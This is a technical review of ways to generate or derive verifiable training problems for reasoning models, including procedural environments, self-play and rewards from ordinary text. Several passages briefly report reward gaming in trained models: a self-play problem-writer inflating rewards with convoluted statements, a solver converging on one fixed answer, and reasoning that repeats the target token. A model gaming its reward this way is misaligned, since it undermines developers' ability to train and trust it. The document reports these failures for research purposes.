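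Model size matters partly because larger models succeed more often before training. The 3-billion-parameter model in the causal study produced too few correct calculations to learn from. But Cheng and colleagues saw similar transfer between subjects at 7 and 32 billion parameters. None of the models trained in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters. The 2026 experiment with Huan and colleagues' problems used models of about the same size as the original experiment, so it could not show whether transfer improves in stronger models.

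The choice of tests also affects the result. Careful calculation often helps with science and planning questions, as it does with mathematics, whereas legal questions may depend on interpreting a long document. Some tests don't let the model write out any reasoning before it answers. On HEAD-QA, for example, the 2026 experiment only compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers. The changes of about one point on that test are therefore weak evidence about whether mathematics training improves medical reasoning.

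## Can programs and models generate the problems?

A short program can generate as many problems as a developer wants, at a chosen difficulty, if another program can check the answers. Training on problems from hundreds of these generators has improved small open models, including one that had almost stopped learning from its original problems. Language models can also write usable generators. But each generator covers one narrow task, and models that invent problems for themselves tend to run out of useful ones.

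### How a problem generator works

A simple generator draws random numbers and inserts them into a question template that asks for them in ascending order. A verifier sorts the same numbers and compares the result with the model's answer. A difficulty setting fixes the length of the list. In RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), Zeng and colleagues use a length of roughly 3 × 1.1^d at level d, which gives 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. The template, generator and verifier together make up an environment.

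The verifier needs some advantage over the model to mark hard problems. In sorting, it can run code while the model has to work by hand. In other tasks, such as Sudoku, checking an answer is easier than finding one. A Sudoku generator starts from a completed grid, shuffles its rows and digits, and blanks out some cells. Solving the puzzle may take a long search, but the verifier only has to confirm that every row, column and block contains each digit once.

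Integration works in a similar way. The generator writes a random function, such as x² sin x, and differentiates it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The problem is to find a function with that derivative. This can be very difficult, but the generator and verifier only need to differentiate, which follows fixed rules. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative in the problem.

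A generator can produce problems that are too hard for any current model and still grade the answers correctly. This removes a limit of filtered collections such as DeepMath-103K, which kept most problems only if an existing model could already solve them.

### Raising the difficulty with the model

RLVE has 400 hand-built environments, which include mathematical operations, logic puzzles and tasks adapted from programming contests. Training in each one starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level in use, the system adds the next level if the model's accuracy is at least 90%, while the current level still gives a training signal. The system draws problems only from the top four levels in use, so a model that has reached level 7 practises on levels 4 to 7.

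Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed difficulty ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the share of effective problems eventually fell to zero. With levels 0 to 100, the model kept learning, but few problems were at a suitable level. The adaptive rule kept the share of effective problems highest. Choosing a good fixed range by hand would also be impractical for a large collection, because the same level is not equally hard in every environment. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, their top levels ranged from 0 to 12.

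One experiment tested whether variety matters by setting aside 50 environments and training each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Every model did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of tasks. However, all the environments came from the same collection, so the result shows transfer only to new puzzles of a broadly similar kind.

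### Restarting a saturated model

Results on outside benchmarks are more informative. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems and had almost stopped improving. Zeng and colleagues then trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours, which raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 GPU-hours instead raised the average by only 0.49 points.

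This is good evidence that the original problems, more than the model's size, limited further improvement. It doesn't show that generated problems are better than other new ones, because the experiment didn't compare them with a fresh set of curated problems.

A separate experiment compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, starting from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. RLVE's average score was about 2 points higher, and its environments were cheaper to build. However, the tests included coding and logic, which favours RLVE over a mathematics-only dataset. The two scored about the same on the AIME. In another comparison, RLVE helped less in science and coding.

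### Can a model design the environments?

Each environment needs an unambiguous question, a generator that produces valid and varied problems, and a verifier that can handle whatever the model writes. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models do this work but could not maintain quality without human help. The models were especially poor at designing tasks in which checking is much easier than solving.

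*RESYN* (He, Weir et al., 2026) got further by generating many candidate environments and discarding the bad ones. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and had it write eight environments for each, review the code and questions, and revise those that failed. They also removed any environment in which Claude's success rate did not fall as the difficulty setting rose. About half of the candidates, 418, remained.

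After training on 16,000 problems from these environments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. Its score rose from 11.2% to 14.3% on the harder BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME.

The BBH gain probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. The gain was much smaller when the prompt included three worked examples, with the untrained model scoring 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%. Many of the keywords also came from showing a model one problem from each BBH task, so the environments cover the same topics as the test. On BBEH, always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 13.1%.

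He and colleagues also compared ways to check the answers. When Claude worked out the reference answers in ordinary language, training raised the BBH score to only 68.8%. When Claude wrote code to calculate them, the score reached 74.9%, almost the same as with code that checked the model's answer directly. In this experiment, running code mattered far more than whether checking was easier than solving.

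The number of environments had a less regular effect. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, training on 25 environments gave a BBH score of 71.2%, 100 gave 69.9% and 400 gave 75.2%. The largest collection did best, but the dip at 100 suggests that the choice of environments, or chance, also matters a good deal.

### Environments from programming contests

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids inventing tasks by starting from programming-contest problems, which come with precise descriptions and correct solutions. For each problem, a language model writes a program that generates random inputs of a chosen size. The model in training has to work out the output without running code, and the contest solution supplies the correct answer.

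They accepted an environment only if several independent solutions agreed when run on the same inputs. The answers also had to vary, so that a model could not succeed by repeating one common answer. From 4,973 contest problems, they obtained 2,739 environments, almost seven times as many as RLVE has.

Training uses 64 environments at a time. Each environment's difficulty rises when the model's accuracy is above a target and falls when it is below. If the difficulty stops rising over ten steps, the system replaces that environment with another from the collection, but may bring it back later, when the model is stronger. The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

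| Training problems | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| RLVE | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SCALER | 40.2 | 54.3 |

Training on an ordinary set of 7,500 problems produced most of the gain. SCALER beat that set by a little over one point on the smaller model and a little over two on the larger. RLVE did worse than both fixed sets on the smaller model. SCALER's lead on the smaller model also depends on how long the system waits before replacing an environment that has become too easy or too hard. When Xu and colleagues changed that wait, the average fell to as low as 38.1.

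The stronger argument for SCALER is that the 4B model's scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps, whereas they levelled off earlier with training on the fixed sets. Scores also improved as the number of environments grew from 8 to 2,739, although Xu and colleagues describe the gains as incremental.

### How different are the puzzles?

Sorting a longer list is harder but needs much the same reasoning as sorting a short one. Xu and colleagues point out that problems from one environment share a few templates and failure modes, so learning can level off once the model masters those patterns. Adding environments helps only if the new ones require different reasoning.

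Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, criticise existing collections such as Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 types of puzzle and game, for relying on tasks with fixed rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Both are planning problems. For planning, Reasoning Core generates the rules as well as the individual problems, including which actions are possible, when each is allowed and what it changes. It has 28 types of task, but each covers a much wider range of problems. Established tools, such as theorem provers and planning programs, check the answers.

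Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- All the tasks are formal, such as logic, planning and equations. They consider transfer to legal or scientific reasoning plausible but have not tested it.
- They ran no RLVR experiments. They expect such varied tasks to need very large numbers of rollouts, so a small run could underestimate their value.
- Their training experiments used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, which learned by predicting text.
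- Some problems may still contain errors, for instance where the wording does not match the formal version that the solver checks.

Mismatches between a problem's wording and its verifier affect every generator. A mismatch does the same damage as a wrong answer key, and the generator can repeat it across thousands of problems.

### Rewriting easy problems

Another approach is to make human-written problems harder. *VeriEvol* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics questions about images. For example, a language model might rewrite a question that only requires reading a value off a chart into one that takes several steps of reasoning. A filter then rejects the new question if it duplicates another, is no harder than the original, or can be answered without the image.

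No program can calculate the answer from the image, so the system confirms it in several steps. A language model first attempts the problem twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree. The system then looks for evidence against each candidate answer, for example by substituting it back into the question, running the arithmetic as code or measuring parts of the image. The system keeps an answer only if it passes every check.

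Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 250,000 worked examples. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 54.7% on five tests. Training on the original questions raised the average to only 55.2%, compared with 57.1% for rewritten questions and 59.1% for rewritten questions with checked answers. Rewriting and checking each added about 2 points, but the researchers say they lacked the resources to test the checking step on its own with matched amounts of data.

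The average score also rose with the number of problems, from 54.5% for 10,000 checked problems to 59.1% for 130,000. But each run made one pass through its data, so runs with more problems also trained for longer. A test with equal training time would show how much of the gain came from the extra problems.

Agreement between checks is weaker evidence than a calculation, because models can make the same mistake. VeriEvol also relied on Google's Gemini-3-flash to prepare the RLVR data for a much smaller model, an option frontier developers do not have.

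### Models that invent their own problems

In self-play, a model trains on problems that it has written itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve tasks about short Python programs. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs them to obtain the output. This gives three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
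- **Abduction:** find an input that produces a given output.
- **Induction:** write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs. Python tests it on other examples that the model has not seen.

The system accepts a proposed program only if it runs without errors, avoids unsafe operations and gives the same output twice. The model then attempts the task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward for proposing the task is 0. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the pass rate, so it is 0.875 for a task that the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. This encourages the model to propose tasks that it can only just solve.

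The researchers supplied no training tasks except one trivial example program. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics still rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best of the comparison models, which had trained on curated problems.

That comparison makes self-play look better than it should, because the best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from a different model, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues started from that model too, self-play reached about 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Coming within two points without any curated problems is still a strong result. The gains from self-play also increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

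Later projects extended the idea to games and to agents that carry out tasks, according to *LongZero* (2026). Some of these projects have no program that can determine the answer. R-Zero, for instance, has the solver attempt each invented question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. This works only while the solver is usually right. As the questions get harder, the most common answer is wrong more often, and training reinforces the mistake. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's answers fell from 79% to 63% during training.

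### What happens over long runs

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, investigated why self-play often breaks down. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written, with and without a filter that admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when they rewarded a prediction only for matching those in the model's other rollouts. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

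The solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct, when the reward depended on agreement. When the reward depended on the programs' real output instead, the collection filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

Self-play also tolerated fewer errors than ordinary RLVR. Accuracy collapsed when the filter let through all the sound programs and 40% of the faulty ones. The formula for faulty verifiers subtracts the second rate from the first, which would give a J of 0.6, and a model training on fixed problems should still improve at that value. In self-play, the bad tasks also influence what the model proposes next, so the errors compound.

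A strict filter prevented the collapse, but the model still stopped improving after about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the problems it proposed were entering the training set.

*R-Diverse* (2026) also found that proposed problems can look varied while repeating the same reasoning. Some runs keep improving for longer. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, the average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds of self-play and to 56.6% after five. Five rounds may be too few to reach the limit.

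In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds on 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean. Lean can check any proof, so an invented problem needs a statement but no answer. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, a second model wrote an easier, related one. A third model, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly worded the new statement was.

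Without the guide, the problem-writer learned to earn rewards with long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements. The solver could prove many of these convoluted statements, but they helped it less with the original ones. Keeping the problem-writer fixed avoided this decline, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the writer produced.

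The full method's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 statements that ordinary training never proved, although it had about twice as many attempts. The 7-billion-parameter solver eventually proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model, but it used an average of about 1,900 attempts per statement, including those spent on invented problems, while the larger model had only four. These scores count statements proved at least once during training, so they do not measure performance on new ones.

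The guide modestly raised the fitted ceiling, from 65.5% to 67.1%. Linking each invented problem to an unsolved one mattered more. When the problem-writer worked without the unsolved statements or the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues had drawn those statements from a collection based mainly on NuminaMath, so even this long run depended on existing problems to direct which new ones were invented.

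## Can ordinary text take the place of curated problems?

A developer can turn any passage of text into a problem with a known answer by hiding part of it and asking the model to predict the missing part. Training on these problems has improved models with up to 14 billion parameters, including two that had almost stopped improving on curated problems. But much of the text in these experiments was competition mathematics or existing questions and answers. Each prediction also takes far more compute than one in ordinary pretraining.

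The methods differ in what they hide and how they score the model's reply. This passage will serve as an example: "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook. A pressure cooker solves the problem."

### Predicting the next token

In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), Dong and colleagues have the model reason before it predicts what comes next. It receives the example up to "the air pressure there is" and writes eight rollouts, each ending in a prediction. A prediction of "lower" earns a reward of 1, as does a longer prediction that exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token. "Reduced" earns 0, although it would be just as true.

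Dong and colleagues present this as a way to turn the vast text collections used in pretraining into material for reinforcement learning. Their experiments, however, used the text of the 4,428 problems and solutions in Omni-MATH. They used a small model to find the tokens that were hard to predict, and trained only on those. Their 1,000 training steps covered 256,000 predictions, or nearly 60 for each problem. The experiments therefore show how to get many more training targets from a curated set, but not whether web pages would work as well.

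Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already reason at length. On the easiest of three sets of held-out tokens, this model predicted 41.6% correctly without reasoning but only 3.3% when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 45.1% correctly with reasoning. On the hardest set, the original model predicted 20.4% correctly without reasoning, and the trained model predicted 23.8% correctly with it.

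The training also helped outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the model's score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%, with gains in 12 of 14 subjects, and on SuperGPQA it rose from 36.1% to 39.0%. Dong and colleagues then applied ordinary RLVR to both the RPT model and the original model, training on 256 problems and testing on 200. The RPT model improved from 56.3% to 58.3%, and the original from 51.2% to 52.7%. The RPT model started about five points higher but gained about as much from RLVR as the original did.

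Ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered the score to 10.7%, so it is a weak baseline for RPT. A better comparison would be RLVR on the Omni-MATH problems themselves, since many of them have answers that a program can check. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test RPT on general text and on a starting model without prior training in reasoning. *LoopRPT*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the method to models that process their internal state several times before each token instead of writing out their reasoning.

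### Rewarding thoughts that help

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the reasoning according to how much it helps the model predict the real next token:

reward = log(probability of the real token after thinking) − log(probability without thinking)

Suppose the model gives "lower" a probability of 0.5 without thinking. A thought about air pressure and boiling raises this to 0.8, so its reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or +0.47. A thought about cold mountain air reduces the probability to 0.25, so its reward is −0.69. The probability without thinking comes from a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model, which keeps the comparison from shifting too quickly.

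The reward is continuous, so two thoughts rarely receive exactly the same amount. This largely avoids groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal, although the differences can still become very small. If all 16 thoughts in a group make the prediction worse, training favours the least harmful one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this still improves the expected reward.

They tested the method on three models. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests, before and after a further stage of supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. Both versions of each model went through the same further stage.

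| Model | Text used for RLP | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after further training | With RLP, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1 billion tokens | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 250 million tokens | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 1 billion tokens | 60.7 | 65.0 | – | – |

The baseline for the smallest model had ordinary pretraining on the same text. The Nemotron baseline had slightly more ordinary pretraining in total than the model it was compared with, and the 14B baseline was the unmodified base model.

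Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains compound with later training, but RLP's lead shrank in both models they trained further. For Nemotron, it fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. After further training, the RLP model had a higher overall average, but when they sampled four answers to each science question, it averaged 64.8% and the model without RLP averaged 66.9%.

Much of the early gain probably came from learning to work through a question before answering. Nemotron had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, so another 250 million are unlikely to have taught it enough science to raise its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 54% to 79%. The limit on thought length during training also had a large effect. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.0% before training, 11.5% after training with thoughts of up to 64 tokens, and 42.2% with thoughts of up to 2,048.

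The kind of text mattered much less. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the same model separately on 170 million tokens from each of six sources, raising its average from 34.2% to between 41.4% and 43.4%. Web text gave 42.1%, slightly better than Omni-MATH, which suggests that the method does not need curated mathematics. This result would also be expected if the training mainly taught a habit of reasoning that any text could encourage. The researchers describe the web source as question-and-answer pairs from web pages, although one of their examples is an ordinary news report.

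In a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, RLP averaged 43.4% and RPT 41.7% when both used the same Omni-MATH text. With compute matched on a more varied dataset, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. RPT may have scored lower because it started from a base model. It gives no training signal until a rollout predicts the right token, and even Dong and colleagues' stronger model rarely did so at first. Dong and colleagues warn that rewards for helpful reasoning can encourage a model to repeat the target token in its thoughts, as happened with an earlier method.

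### Predicting whole sentences

A sentence contains more meaning than a token, but a writer can express the same meaning in many ways. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) therefore uses a second language model to judge whether a predicted sentence means the same as the original. Given the first sentence of the example, the model being trained must predict the second. "So pasta needs more time" would earn a reward of 1. In another version of the task, the model sees the first and third sentences and fills in the one between them.

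The judge initially required the prediction to match a single sentence. This rule excluded too many good predictions, because the model often wrote the equivalent of several sentences. Li and colleagues changed the rule to accept any prediction whose meaning matches the beginning of the real continuation, which made training more stable and improved the results.

Their text came from sources including Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, so it was much closer to ordinary text than RPT's. But they also added curated questions and answers to improve mathematical reasoning. The table shows single-attempt scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, which had first been trained to follow instructions.

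| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 83.6 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Sentence prediction | 87.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| RLVR | 89.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Sentence prediction, then RLVR | 90.6 | 29.9 | 29.0 |

Sentence prediction came close to RLVR on the AIME, and combining the two gave the best scores. The curated mathematics may explain part of these results, and the model trained with both methods also had more training in total. A run using only the web text would show more clearly whether ordinary text can replace curated problems.

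Scores rose in other subjects too. On MMLU-Pro, the 4B model improved from 59.7% to 64.8% and an 8B model from 64.9% to 68.3%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained almost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, but it started at 16.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of its gain probably came from giving readable answers.

### Many continuations, and a lot of compute

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but text can continue in many ways. After the first sentence of the example, a writer might reasonably have mentioned climbers making tea. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) argues that this variety makes next-token rewards a poor substitute for verifiable ones. Li and colleagues' judge accepts different wording but would still reject a sensible sentence on another subject.

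This probably slows learning more than it misdirects it, as with a verifier that rejects some correct answers. If good reasoning makes the real continuation even slightly more likely, training can still favour that reasoning, though it may need many more examples.

More examples are expensive, because the model writes long rollouts for each prediction:

| Method | Target | Rollouts per target | Maximum tokens per rollout | Maximum tokens per target |
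|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | Token | 8 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| RLP | Token | 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Sentence prediction | Sentence | 8 | 8,192 | 65,536 |

At these limits, applying RLP to every token in a one-billion-token collection would require generating about 33 trillion tokens of reasoning, more than twice the number of tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead apply it to one randomly chosen token per document. In their runs on 170 million tokens of text, they rewarded only about 100,000 predictions. Even so, each training step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning on the same 32 chips.

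The extra compute can still be worthwhile. RLP on 170 million tokens gave Qwen3-1.7B an average score of 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimate that the ordinary pretraining took at least as much compute. But RLVR on curated problems also needs long rollouts, so a developer has to decide whether to use them on a hard problem or on a random word. Text provides an almost unlimited supply of targets, but they are not all as informative as a well-chosen problem.

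### Hiding the important steps

In *Golden Goose*, Lu and colleagues choose more carefully what to hide. They have OpenAI's GPT-5 remove several consecutive sentences or steps that are important to a passage's reasoning, then write plausible but wrong replacements similar in style and length to the original. In the example, GPT-5 might hide "because the air pressure there is lower" and offer alternatives such as "because the air there is colder". The model in training sees the passage with the gap and picks an option to fill it. The verifier only has to compare the chosen letter with the right one.

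Lu and colleagues used this method to make more than 0.7 million tasks, called GooseReason, from three collections that ordinary RLVR could use only in part:

- **Mathematics:** about 600,000 questions and answers from an online forum, including many proofs.
- **Programming:** machine-written questions with solutions but no tests.
- **Science and other subjects:** 650,000 questions and answers from nearly 12,000 university textbooks, including medicine and economics.

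All three consist of questions with answers, so the main dataset mostly makes existing problems checkable rather than replacing them. Lu and colleagues used raw web pages only for a separate cybersecurity set of about 180,000 tasks. Because web pages are noisier, they first had GPT-5 extract or summarise a useful passage. They then removed tasks that the model solved in all 16 rollouts.

When Lu and colleagues asked a heavily trained model to write the missing text itself, it failed every rollout on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks. It tended to solve the whole problem from the beginning instead of filling the gap. Multiple choice made the tasks easier, but with only three options most were too easy, because the model could find flaws in the wrong options without working out the missing steps. With nine options, it had both successes and failures on more than 70% of the tasks.

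### Two saturated models

The heavily trained model was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had started improving again when Zeng and colleagues trained it on RLVE's generated puzzles. Only about 25% of the 136,000 problems in its original training set still produced a mix of correct and incorrect answers over 16 rollouts. About 70% of GooseReason's problems did, which added more than 450,000 effective problems, 13 times as many as remained in the original set.

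Those counts include some noise, because multiple-choice tasks can look effective when the model is only guessing. With nine options, a model guessing at random would get at least one correct answer in 16 rollouts with probability 1 − (8/9)^16, or about 85%. Higher test scores are better evidence that the model learned something from the new tasks.

Lu and colleagues trained the model for another 1,100 GPU-hours, either on the original problems alone or on those problems plus GooseReason. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

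| Subject | Original problems | GooseReason added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Coding | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| Science | 0.13 | 3.48 |

Lu and colleagues also tested the RLVE version of this model, which had trained for about as long. It did very well in mathematics but gained only 0.62 points in science. That fits the difference in content, since GooseReason includes textbook science and RLVE consists of formal tasks. But the science comparison favours GooseReason because its tasks were mixed with the original problems, which already covered some science, whereas the RLVE run used only its own environments.

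A stronger model stopped improving much sooner. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned quickly from the original problems for about 300 steps and then levelled off, whereas the 1.5B model had kept improving for more than 2,000. Lu and colleagues continued training the 4B model from step 333 in two ways:

| Test area | At step 333 | Original problems, 156 more steps | GooseReason added, 270 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
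| Mathematics | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Coding | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Logic and other puzzles | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

Averaged over mathematics, coding and science, the model's score fell 0.79 points when it trained on the original problems and rose 2.27 points with GooseReason. The original problems still helped slightly in the other two areas. Across all five areas, the changes were −0.26 and +1.66 points, so the run on the original problems is better described as levelling off than as getting worse.

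The run with GooseReason was also much longer. More steps on the original problems might have changed the other run's result, although its falling mathematics and science scores make a large recovery unlikely. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the original 4B model for 200 steps with and without the new tasks. The version with GooseReason scored higher at the same number of steps, so unequal training time cannot explain the whole advantage.

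As with RLVE, models that had almost stopped improving began to improve again when trained on new problems. The 4B model saturated faster, which supports the claim that stronger models use up problems sooner. But the two models differ in more than strength, and a comparison of only two models cannot show how quickly a leading commercial model would exhaust the same set.

### Guessing and the need for GPT-5

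A model trained on multiple-choice tasks could learn to eliminate bad options instead of reasoning towards an answer. It might also learn to distinguish GPT-5's writing from a forum user's, since GPT-5 wrote the wrong options and the right one came from the source. The results are evidence against this as the main explanation, because most of the tests in the saturation experiments were not multiple-choice.

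The cybersecurity results are less clear on this point. After only 100 training steps on the web-based tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyber threats, where the score rose from 63.4% to 73.8%. The other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. Practice with that format may have helped, but the experiment still shows that web pages can supply usable tasks in a field where Lu and colleagues had found no open RLVR data.

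Frontier developers have no stronger model to write the problems, as GPT-5 did for Lu and colleagues, but they could use their own models because writing these problems is easier than solving them. The text already contains the right answer, so the model only needs to choose what to hide and invent convincing alternatives. It is uncertain whether a model can write wrong options that are difficult enough for it to keep improving from them, because Lu and colleagues used GPT-5's problems to train much smaller models.

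The source text also has to be correct. Some of the forum solutions are incomplete, and an error in one becomes an error in the answer key. GPT-5 could also accidentally write an alternative that is true. Either mistake would do as much harm as any other error in the answer key.

### Scoring the reference answer

Questions with written answers can supply a reward even if nobody turns them into multiple-choice tasks. Suppose the question is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the reference answer is "the air pressure is lower". The model writes its reasoning, and the training program calculates how likely the model is to continue with the reference answer. Reasoning that makes this answer more likely earns a higher reward. No verifier has to check the model's answer, but each question still needs a reference answer.

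Methods differ in how they turn the probabilities into a reward. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole answer. RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), subtracts the score the answer gets without the reasoning. Other methods use the logarithm of the probability.

The choice between using an answer's probability or its logarithm as the reward matters most for long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.33, but a 100-token answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Reasoning that raises the probability per token to 0.85 makes the long answer over 400 times as likely, but a reward based on probability barely changes because both values are almost zero. The logarithm rises from −22.3 to −16.3, which gives training a clear signal.

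These rewards can distinguish good answers from bad ones in subjects where simple rules fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which RLPR's reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model acting as a verifier. But probability rewards still score correct answers too low when their wording differs from the reference. For example, "Thinner air presses less on the water" supports the same conclusion but may not make the exact reference answer much more likely.

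In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) compared a likelihood reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on the same 21,204 mathematics and general questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Right or wrong | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Likelihood of the reference answer | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

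The likelihood reward helped on general questions but made no difference to the average in mathematics and science. GeneralThinker adds an adjustment for each token of the reasoning, based on how much more likely the token becomes when the model can see the answer. It limits these adjustments so that they cannot turn an encouraged token into a discouraged one. Without limits, the adjustments lowered the general score from 36.4% to 34.3%.

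Part of GeneralThinker's lead in mathematics comes from one test of 40 contest problems, on which it solved 12 and a model trained with the likelihood reward alone solved 8. The models had at most 7 billion parameters. Piao and Park also warn that the token adjustments may favour words that reveal the answer or match its format, even if they contribute nothing to the reasoning.

Long texts are a harder test, and the most relevant one for replacing curated problems. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with short answers and on long answers such as proofs. On the short answers, log-probability rewards matched or beat right-or-wrong rewards when the model always chose its most likely next token, but did worse when it sampled its answers at random. With sampling,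 for instance, the Llama model scored 34.7% on MATH with the log-probability reward and 41.4% with the right-or-wrong reward.

On the long answers, VeriFree's reward produced little or no improvement, as expected from the calculation above. The log-probability reward made the models better at predicting the reference text, but they almost stopped reasoning. The Llama model's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the start and end markers. The models trained this way did about as well as models given supervised fine-tuning with no reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added incentives to keep the reasoning long, performance fell.

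RLP did not have this problem, although it also uses log-probabilities. This may be because RLP trains only the thoughts, while the log-probability method also trains the model to produce the reference text directly, so the model can improve without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that a model writing a long answer has time to do the necessary reasoning internally. Their runs may also have been too short. They note that JEPO, an earlier method based on log-probabilities, overtook supervised fine-tuning on long answers only after about ten times as much training.

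## Has a shortage of problems held back the leading models?

The question has no firm answer because the leading American companies don't publish how many problems they train on or the full cost of their reinforcement learning. Chinese developers of strong open models disclose more, and their reports describe extensive work on generating good tasks automatically. The leading models have kept improving quickly on work that a program can check, so a shortage of problems has not stopped progress on such work, although it may have slowed it. A shortage may matter more for work that is hard to check.

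### Compute and problem counts

DeepSeek spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, 3.75% of the compute it had used to pretrain the base model. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased training compute about tenfold over o1, but gave neither amount. The other figures in the table come from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, and from two SemiAnalysis articles, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) and the later one by Kourabi and Patel. SemiAnalysis estimated the percentages for Google and Alibaba, which cover all training after pretraining.

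| Developer and model | Compute | Problems |
|---|---|---|
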